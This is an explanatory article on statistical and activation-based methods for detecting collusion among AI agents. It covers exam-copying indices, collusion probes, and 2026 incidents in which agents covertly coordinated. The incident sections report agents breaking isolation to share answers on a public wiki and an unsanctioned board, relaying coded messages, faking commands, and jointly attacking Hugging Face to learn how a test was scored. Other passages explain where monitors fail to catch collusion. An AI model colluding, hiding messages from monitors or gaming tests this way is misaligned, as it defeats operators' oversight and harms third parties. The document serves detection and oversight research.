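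Researchers define "collusion" and "coordination" differently. Rose and colleagues require communication for collusion, but they count watching another agent's actions as communication, so the pricing algorithms could be colluding under their definition. They use "coordination" even for agents that act alike without communicating, which is parallel behaviour in the sense above. Foxabbott and colleagues had earlier said that agents collude if they jointly gain at a victim's expense. Rose and colleagues object that language models may have no consistent interests by which to measure a gain, so they ask instead whether the operator regards the agents' actions as harmful.

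### How agents converge by seeing one another's choices

In De Marzo and colleagues' simulations, each agent started with one of the two options, assigned at random. The program then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. In groups of 50, agents using Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those using Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

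The average opinion of a group of N agents is m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, where N₊ agents favour the first option and N₋ the second. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the agents favour the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses that option with probability 0.69, and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 0.55, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1, because tanh(βm) is close to βm when m is small.

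Full agreement requires a stronger pull toward the majority. In a unanimous group, each agent dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when β = (ln N)/2, which De Marzo and colleagues give as the threshold for full agreement. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β fell as the group grew, so each has a size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. The estimated size is about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The more capable models could generally agree in larger groups, though all of these models are now old.

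The agents in each group ran on the same model, so they might have preferred the same option. The fitted curve makes this unlikely, because it gives each option a probability of 50% when the group is evenly split. But someone who saw only one group's final answers couldn't tell conformity from a shared preference. Repeating the run would help, because a shared preference produces the same winner every time, while conformity favours whichever option gets ahead early.

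The experiment shows influence but not collusion, since the agents had nothing to gain by agreeing. ScienceAlert also notes that the results do not show an intention to cooperate. But De Marzo told the site that, in later work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful states through conformity alone, and that removing the original cause did not always reverse the change.

### From a similarity score to collusion

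The usual argument for collusion runs as follows:

1. The outputs are more similar than the null distribution predicts.
2. Therefore they are dependent, which means that knowing one helps to predict the other even after allowing for the model, prompt and files that the agents share.
3. Therefore the agents were in contact.
4. Therefore they colluded.

If each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of being right, given that the previous ones are, the conclusion is only about 51% likely.

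Similar outputs do not establish dependence between agents if the null distribution leaves out something the agents share, such as their weights or their prompt. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues compared a model from Google with one from the company Writer and found that, on questions both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. The models did not communicate during the test, so the best guess is that they have a common origin. If the null distribution were built from unrelated models, two agents running on these models would appear to be colluding. Comparing the agents with isolated copies of the same two models would show that this agreement is normal for the pair.

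It also helps to compare the agents' outputs from before and after they could have interacted. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that agents were far more alike than people before any interaction, and that people then adjusted their behaviour more than the agents did. Someone who looked only at the end of the discussion could easily attribute the agents' agreement to the discussion. If contact made two agents more alike, their similarity should rise after the contact, and by more than it does between agents that worked in isolation for the same time.

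Two agents' outputs can be dependent because the agents shared a source, even if they had no contact. Both may have found the same web page, or a tool may have returned the same faulty result to both. To rule out a common source, the investigator needs logs of what each agent read and a shared detail, such as an invented file name, that doesn't appear in those logs. The evidence of contact is stronger if one agent used the detail first and the other had a way to see it. Operators can also prepare by placing a different random string in each agent's files. If one agent's string turns up in another agent's output, the two were almost certainly in contact, directly or through an intermediary.

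Even when agents are known to have been in contact, their outputs may be similar because of imitation or permitted cooperation. An agent that finds another's answer on a shared drive may copy it without the other agent doing anything, and the operators may have set up the drive for that purpose. Evidence of collusion would include an advantage that the operators had ruled out, or steps that make sense only if another agent does its part. The strongest test is to rerun the task with the channel closed. Rose and colleagues' full definition requires that removing a communication would have stopped the harmful action, but in practice they drop this requirement because investigators often can't rerun events. An operator who has saved the agents' starting states and tools may be able to rerun the task, but one rerun is not enough because the agents' outputs are randomly sampled.

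### How exam-copying statistics use wrong answers

Exam boards have long had to judge whether two candidates' answers match too often. Matching wrong answers are more informative than matching right ones, as they are with models.

The K index, which Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, describes, was developed for this purpose at Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. It starts with a suspected source who got w questions wrong. If the suspected copier gave the same wrong answer on x of them, and the probability of such a match on any one question is P, then

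K = Σ C(w, j) Pʲ (1 − P)^(w − j), summed from j = x to w,

where C(w, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions from w. K is therefore the probability of at least x matches without copying. The software guide *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics* gives the example of a source with 20 wrong answers and a copier who shares 18 of them. Swapping the two candidates can change the result, so the investigator has to say who is suspected of copying from whom.

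The omega index (ω) uses right and wrong answers. A statistical model estimates, for each question i, the probability Pᵢ that a candidate of the copier's ability would independently choose the source's answer. If h is the number of matching answers, then

ω = (h − ΣPᵢ) / √(ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)).

The index divides the number of matches beyond the expected number by the standard deviation. A match on a right answer that the copier had a 90% chance of giving adds only 0.1 to the excess, while a match on a wrong answer with a 5% chance adds 0.95. According to *Wollack Omega*, Wollack built the index in 1997 by putting a better model of how candidates answer into an index from 1977. *Detecting Answer Copying* describes an alternative that calculates the exact distribution of chance matches from such a model.

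These methods transfer well to AI agents and should work better in one respect, because an investigator can run isolated copies of an agent 200 times on the same test and count how often each wrong answer appears. An exam board can't have a candidate repeat a test that many times with no neighbour to copy from.

### Six identical errors

Suppose two agents answer 100 questions with four options each. Each agent gets 20 wrong, and on six questions they choose the same wrong option. If the errors fall on questions at random, both agents should be wrong on 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or four, questions on average. If two wrong answers to the same question match with probability q, the expected number of identical errors is λ = 4q. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives the probability of six or more:

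P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2! + λ³/3! + λ⁴/4! + λ⁵/5!).

| Wrong answers that match | Expected identical errors | Chance of six or more | Pairs expected among 499,500 | Identical errors needed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1.3 | 1 in 400 | 1,260 | 12 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 1 in 28 | 17,800 | 15 |
| 87% | 3.5 | 1 in 7 | 69,800 | 18 |

The one-in-three rate assumes that agents choose randomly among the wrong options. The 60% rate is Kim and colleagues' average on Helm, so it is a much better baseline. The 87% is the Colombian figure, applied here as if it described pairs of models. When only the baseline changes, a result that looked suspicious would occur in one innocent pair out of seven.

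The Poisson approximation somewhat overstates these probabilities. If each agent makes exactly 20 errors, the chance is about 1 in 1,070 for a rate of one in three, and 1 in 53 for a rate of 60%. But assuming that all questions are equally hard understates the probabilities by more. If both agents' errors all fall on the same 40 hard questions, they would both get ten of the same questions wrong on average, instead of four. At a rate of 60%, they would then make six identical errors on average, so the result would be ordinary.

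A single match rate also doesn't show differences between questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. A match is much better evidence of collusion on a question where wrong answers are scattered than on one where most models choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' average also compares different models, and two agents running on the same model will probably match more often.

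### Correcting for 499,500 pairs

The probabilities in the table apply to two agents whom the investigator chose in advance. Someone who searches all 1,000 agents for the most similar pair compares 499,500 pairs, any of which could match by coincidence. At a match rate of 60%, about 17,800 innocent pairs would, on average, have at least six identical errors. Each agent belongs to 999 pairs, but this overlap doesn't change the expected number.

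A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk, the threshold for each pair is 0.05/499,500, or about 1 in 10 million. The correction remains valid when the tests overlap. At a rate of 60%, two agents would need 15 identical errors out of 20 to pass (last column of the table), compared with 12 under the exact calculation.

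This makes small amounts of copying almost impossible to find. If an agent copies ten answers from another that is right 80% of the time, it copies only two errors on average. Copying is easier to detect on a longer test. If the same two agents made 60 identical errors on 1,000 questions, where one would expect 24, the chance of that many by coincidence would be about 1 in 2 billion, which would remain significant well after the correction. However, a long test will also flag innocent pairs if the baseline is slightly too low.

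Evidence other than similarity can reduce the number of tests. If a log shows that one agent opened a forbidden channel, the investigator only has to compare that agent with the other 999. The threshold for each pair is then 1 in 20,000, and 11 identical errors are enough at a rate of 60%. The smaller correction is valid only if the investigator singled out the agent for a reason other than the similarity.

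Simulating the null distribution is harder at such low probabilities. An investigator would need about 10 million null pairs, which takes nearly 4,500 isolated agents, to see even one pair beyond a threshold of 1 in 10 million. Smith (2022) describes a simpler method for screening pairs of test takers. It also makes sense to screen every pair of agents with a simple formula, then run isolated copies for the few that stand out.

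### Collusion that leaves similar text and collusion that does not

Comparing outputs can find only collusion that makes them more alike. Whether it does depends on how the agents work together.

| Form of collusion | What the outputs have in common | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed answers | the same errors or unusual details | wrong answers, weighted by how rare they are |
| Shared code | the same structure, perhaps with new variable names | code after normalising the names |
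| Repeated phrases | wording that the agents agreed to use | long common substrings that are absent from the prompt |
| Divided roles | perhaps nothing | who did what, and in what order |
| Coded messages | nothing visible | whether one agent's actions follow information that only another had |

Agents that divide up a task may produce outputs that are less alike than chance would predict. Suppose five agents each have to inspect ten files from the same list of 100. If they choose at random and independently, the probability that no two agents pick the same file is about 1 in 320,000. Agents on the same model would probably favour the same files, so a perfect division by chance would be even less likely. A search for high similarity would still rank these agents among the least suspicious in the pool. Collusion isn't the only possible explanation, since a scheduling program may have assigned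 the files.

Coded messages are harder to notice. An agent may use the wording of an ordinary sentence to pass information to a partner, under a scheme they agreed on earlier. The partner's reply need not resemble that sentence. With enough repetitions, an investigator could check whether the partner's decisions track facts it had no legitimate way to know. But the investigator has to guess which facts matter, and an honest agent may reach the same decision by luck.

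### Looking inside the agents

Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether a monitor can detect hidden collusion from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In the main part, four agents form a committee and vote on a decision. In half the runs, two of them get instructions to steer the vote and a private channel beforehand. In another part, a card game, one agent tracks the cards and uses innocent-looking conversation to tell its partner how to bet.

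Language models given transcripts of the card games could not tell the coded conversations from the honest ones unless they were also given examples of such codes. When the examples came from the committee task instead of the card games, Claude Sonnet identified 11 of the 20 colluding games.

Rose and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that score each agent from its activations. One method takes the highest score in the group, while another compares the two highest scores with the rest. A third measures the cosine similarity between the agents' activations, as one might compare embeddings of their outputs. For each of four models, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the card games, although the probes were trained only on committees. AUROC is the same as the AUC in the loss tests, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

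These figures are a limited guide to real use. In another set of tasks, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method on Llama 3.1 70B caught only 38% of colluding runs when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of honest ones. The card games included only 20 honest runs, so a method that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

The agents in NARCBench collude because they are told to. To test collusion that arises without instructions, Rose and colleagues used a setting in which two agents approve or reject each other's work but a bug prevents them from checking it properly. By their count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents put the collusion into words in only two of those. Three of the five detection methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may just have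 shown poor judgement. Their definition of collusion also requires at least two colluders, so a round in which only one agent misbehaved would not count.

### What collusion probes detect

A probe trained on instructed colluders and uninstructed honest agents may learn to detect the instruction instead of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. NARCBench's type of probe did not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Using unrelated prompts as the baseline for similarity has the same flaw, because the comparison group again differs from the suspects in more than the property being tested.

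A new probe, trained on refusers as well, caught 86% of attempts at collusion before the vote, with 1% false alarms. But it was mostly detecting the instruction and a note telling the refusers that they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the text that the model processed, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Removing text also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could account for part of the drop.

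Scoring runs after the vote has another problem. A rule that flagged any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion, without using any activations. The same rule could not detect anything before the vote. Language models that read the discussion had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote, but only 0.67 before it.

The public discussion often contained little evidence of collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a program that used every member's stated position in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Attempts without this public support usually failed, though, and made up only 19% of the successful ones.

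Some of the signal in the activations does concern the agent's decision. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 for separating colluders from refusers without the instruction. A version trained on a larger number of honest agents caught 45% of collusion attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. At those rates, if one committee in 1,000 colluded, only about 4% of the alarms would be real.

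Probes may be more useful when the monitor can't see why an agent has a harmful goal. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a goal into the weights of some agents and didn't mention collusion in the prompt. The probe that had mostly detected instructions separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of over 0.99, but at its original threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest runs. The experiments used fairly small models in two simulated tasks. Probes also require access to a model's internals, so someone who can see only a commercial model's outputs can't use them.

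Mohsin and Rahman also tested episodes from the setting in which agents approve each other's work. Their probe did no better than guessing, but a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues found almost no open discussion of collusion when they ran a similar setup. How openly agents discuss collusion can therefore vary widely even when the task is nearly the same.

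## Coordination tests on the agent incidents of 2026

Two large groups of agents wrote openly to one another in 2026, so investigators had evidence of contact before anyone ran a statistical test. One group left answers on a public wiki. The other used a system inside OpenAI and later hacked Hugging Face. The first statistical test on the wiki posts gave a highly significant but worthless result.

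### The wiki message board

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes about 18,000 posts on DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers, by agents that called themselves OpenAI models. The agents were working on timed research questions, set in several rounds, and shared the answers with one another. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

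Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. The agents began posting on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator noticed and started cleaning up on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

The investigators found the wiki by guessing where agents might write. After the Hugging Face attack, they asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of websites agents could leave text on. Its list included early wikis, and a follow-up question led them to one family of old wiki software. They told Reuters they came across the posts in late August.

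They then had to link the posts to one another and to OpenAI. Many agents signed their posts or said which company's models they were, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (Ars Technica, 2026) counts 3,700 self-given names. About 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. Many other companies also use Azure, so this alone is weak evidence. But in a news report that Willison quotes, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier.

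Any test that counts "different agents" on this wiki counts different names, because the public data contain the wiki's logs but not the agents' own transcripts. The number of names may differ from the number of agents, since one agent may have used several names and two agents may have picked the same one.

### A test that could only succeed

Murtuza took the public data, which contain 14,591 revisions (saved edits) on 4,579 pages, and asked whether different agents tended to edit the same page at about the same time. He used a permutation test, which reshuffles labels many times to see how often chance alone gives the observed result:

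1. Pair up revisions of the same page that agents made close together in time (within 24 hours in the final version).
2. Count the pairs whose authors differ.
3. Reassign the agents' names to the revisions at random, count again, and repeat this many times.

In step 1 of his first attempt, the program dropped every pair with a single author. This is an easy mistake to make if the same code also draws a network of links between different agents. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent. Reshuffling the names gives some of these pairs the same author twice, so the reshuffled count of cross-agent pairs can never exceed the real count and will almost always be lower.

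Suppose a page has four posts, the first two by agent A and the last two by agent B. Four of the six possible pairs are cross-agent, and the faulty program keeps only those. There are six ways to assign two A's and two B's to the posts. All four kept pairs are cross-agent in two of these arrangements, but only two are in each of the others, so the average is 2.7. The real count of four is above that average and therefore looks like coordination. If the program keeps all six pairs, the cross-agent count is four in every arrangement, so the page provides no evidence either way.

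The faulty test gave a p-value of 0.0004998 (1/2,001), the lowest that a test with 2,000 reshuffles can produce. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs.

### The agent-blind test

The corrected program forms the pairs without using author identity. In the main version, it also leaves out eight very busy pages and all agents with fewer than five edits. This leaves 6,467 revisions by 606 agents, which make 27,162 pairs. In 24,052 of these pairs (88.55%), the two revisions are by different agents.

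Chance alone would produce more pairs by different agents than Murtuza found. Murtuza doesn't give the average of the reshuffled counts, but we can estimate it. If each agent had written an equal share, about 10.7 revisions, two random revisions would have the same author only 0.15% of the time. About 41 of the 27,162 pairs would then be same-agent, while the real number is 3,110. Unequal shares would raise the expected number, but the p-value of 2/2,001 implies that none of the reshuffles reached 3,110. The result is therefore significant in the opposite direction from coordination, with more same-agent clustering than chance would produce. Murtuza attributes this to single agents building up long pages of links in one sitting.

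He repeated the test with other minimum numbers of edits, and the result went in the same direction each time. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from his percentages and rounded.

| Minimum edits per agent | Pairs | Cross-agent share | Cross-agent pairs | Same-agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% | 58,300 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% | 39,000 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% | 24,100 | 3,100 |
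| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% | 7,300 | 2,000 |

Murtuza reads the falling share as a sign that prolific agents return to their own pages. But some of the fall comes from removing agents with only one edit. These agents can't form same-agent pairs, so removing them removes only cross-agent pairs.

None of this refutes the relaying, because the test uses only who edited a page and when, not what they wrote. An agent that posts its answers to three rounds on one page within a day creates three same-agent pairs. Another agent that reads and uses those answers without posting anything creates no pairs. Successful relaying can therefore push the result towards same-agent clustering.

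The test was also unlikely to detect coordination. If chance alone makes about 99.85% of pairs cross-agent, the real share can exceed that by at most 0.15 percentage points. For the test to detect coordination, agents would have had to almost never edit the same page twice in a day. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power.

Its null distribution also unrealistically assumes that an agent scatters its edits over the wiki at random. Any agent that works on one page for an hour violates that assumption, whether or not it has read anyone else's posts. Reshuffling whole editing sessions instead of single edits would remove this effect. Murtuza instead suggests the quadratic assignment procedure, which puts the links between agents in a table and reshuffles the rows and columns together. This preserves more of the structure of the data.

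The direct evidence that agents relayed answers is in the text of the revisions. Of the 13,692 revisions that Murtuza analysed, 4,320 (31.6%) contain the agents' vocabulary for passing on answers, such as references to a round, a timer or a confirmed result. However, these messages do not show that another agent used the answers.

### Busy pages, early filters and missing words

Murtuza left eight pages out of the test, including the front page, which alone had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Adding them would raise the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so eight of the 2,655 pages would supply 95% of the pairs. The cross-agent share would rise to 95.17%. Most of the closeness in time in these added pairs is not evidence of influence, because almost every visitor to a wiki passes through its front page or its test page.

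But the agents and the moderator also fought hardest over the front page. Agents defaced it, and the moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza at first removed the busy pages from his whole analysis, which excluded this episode. He then put them back everywhere except in the pair test and similar analyses. He could also have kept them in the pair test but reshuffled names only within each page, so that a page's popularity could not produce a significant result by itself.

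Filtering agents too early caused a similar loss. Murtuza had removed agents with few edits before his program matched edits to the moderator's deletions. The count of agents that restored pages therefore missed any agent that appeared only once and restored a deleted page. Changing the order didn't solve the problem. The program still matched none of the 5,217 deletions because page names were written differently in two of the data files. After he reconciled the names, it matched 3,969.

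He also found 62 revisions, under 53 names, already marked in the data as the first recreation of a deleted page. The total doesn't separate agents that restored their own pages from agents that restored someone else's, and only restoring someone else's page would be evidence of cooperation.

With the deletions matched, Murtuza compared each page's activity in the weeks before and after a deletion. Pages had on average 0.6 fewer revisions afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Some of that fall is probably an artifact of the test, much like the result of the first pair test. Somebody has to write a page before the moderator can delete it, so a new page always has at least one edit in the week before and may have none after. Activity on the whole wiki also stopped on 22 June. A comparison with undeleted pages of the same age would show how much of the fall the deletions caused.

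The third mistake was a poor choice of keywords. To find messages between agents, Murtuza first searched for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found only 33 revisions. He became suspicious when the count stayed at 33 after he added 3,175 revisions, including those of the front page. He then read a sample of the posts and saw that the agents used other words. "Relay" appears in 2,868 of the 14,591 revisions, references to numbered rounds in 3,058, and lines signed with an agent's name in 3,592. The new list raised the count to 4,320.

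He checked 132 of the revisions the new list had found, and every one contained at least one of the list's more reliable terms. False alarms are therefore probably rare, but the check doesn't measure recall. Someone would have to read a random sample of the 9,372 revisions the list did not select to estimate that.

Of the revisions made within a day of another agent's edit to the same page, 37% used the relaying vocabulary, compared with about 22% of the other revisions (calculated from Murtuza's figures). This fits with agents replying to one another, although the comparison includes the busy pages, which could account for some of the difference.

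### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence on the Hugging Face hack came from inside OpenAI, so it is much more complete. In July 2026 the company gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

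In its own August report, OpenAI traces the first such board to May. Staff noticed the board from the activity itself. On 27 June, for example, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but they decided they did not need to stop the run. The company took the system that held the board offline in early July, and agents built a new board on 8 July.

Neither investigation relied on similarity between texts. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and written reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files, along with about 63,000 other messages.

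To connect the board to the transcripts, researchers drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The researchers concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Tracing the messages also showed that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent, which outsiders can't check on the wiki.

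The investigators sorted messages with search patterns and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to look through every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made errors they did not catch for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident and ran about 5% of the agents. The transcripts are not fully reliable either. At least 96 contain commands or results that the agents faked, although all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

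The evidence that agents influenced one another is still strong. On 11 July, after one agent posted a working method on the board, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The timing alone doesn't prove influence, but some agents also wrote in their reasoning that they were dropping another project because of what they had read. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

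Most of the transcripts were included because they mentioned the board's address, so they can't be used to show that most agents used the board. Concluding that would repeat the mistake in the first wiki test. The set also leaves out agents that had the same tasks but never found the board, and their behaviour would be the natural baseline.

A similarity score would have revealed little about how the agents' mailboxes originated. On 9 July, one agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent created an inbox. In its reasoning, it treated the idea as new and said the main list had become too long, so Wijk and colleagues believe that it invented the inbox independently. A third agent's inbox appeared about eight hours later, and within seven minutes another agent had looked at it and decided to copy the arrangement. The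 folders have similar names and the same purpose, and only the reasoning logs distinguish the independent invention from the copy.

Agents can also share a habit because of their training. According to OpenAI, the agents that built the July board had been in training while the earlier board existed. Willison suggests that training might also explain how so many agents found the same German wiki, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If Willison is right, agents with no contact during the task could still go to the same place and write in the same format. The null distribution should therefore come from the same trained version of the model, because an older version might lack the habit.

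### Tracing a relayed answer from post to post

A similarity search could show how answers moved across the wiki, which neither the pair test nor the keyword count does. The 14,591 revisions make about 106 million pairs, which a program comparing a million pairs a second would finish in less than two minutes. The search should compare only the text that each edit added, because a saved version of a wiki page usually repeats everything already on the page, and successive versions would match whatever the edit added.

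The program would look for long common substrings and rare details, such as an unusual number or a misspelt name, and link each post to earlier posts that contain the same text or detail. Put in time order, these links would show how an answer could have spread from post to post. The same search would find copies of deleted pages that agents had saved under other titles. On 19 June, for instance, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. Listing the most frequent shared phrases would also have revealed the word "relay" without a list of keywords.

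Only OpenAI could run isolated copies of these agents as a baseline, but outsiders could compare agents that answered before a post appeared with agents that answered after it. They could concentrate on wrong answers, because correct answers will agree even if no agent relayed them.

Suppose an agent posts a wrong answer to a question. Two of the 40 agents that answered before the post gave the same wrong answer, as did 12 of the 40 that answered after it. If the post had no effect, the 14 matching answers should be spread over the two groups at random, and 12 or more would land in the later group in about one of every 310 reshuffles. This is good evidence of relaying for a single question chosen in advance, but an investigator who tested 1,000 questions would expect about three such results by chance.

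Gaps in the record would weaken this comparison. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had credible finds on 23 more sites and said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds point to agent activity before and after the period in the original report. An agent in the earlier group might therefore have read the answer on another site, which would make the two groups more alike and some of the relaying harder to detect.

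For the Hugging Face agents, the logs already show who wrote most messages, so a similarity search would be most useful for finding contact outside the board. Wijk and colleagues know that agents also exchanged files through other services. A program could search for long strings that appear in two agents' transcripts but not on the board or in their tasks. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so a suffix array would suit this search better than a score for each pair of transcripts. Some matches may still come from a public file that both agents downloaded.

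The null distribution should come from agents that never opened the board in the same experiments. Those agents are not a random sample, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for another way to succeed. The investigator should therefore compare agents with the same task, as well as each agent's work before and after it first read the board.

Before searching the board, the program would have to unpack its files, because agents compressed most of the files they shared and a small change in a file can alter much of its compressed form. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files they had identified. The board also contains 3,115 automated log messages from the investigation period. If these were all near-duplicates of one another, they would make about 4.9 million matching pairs, and the few pairs that reveal an unknown channel would be hard to find among them,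 much as the front page would have dominated the wiki test.
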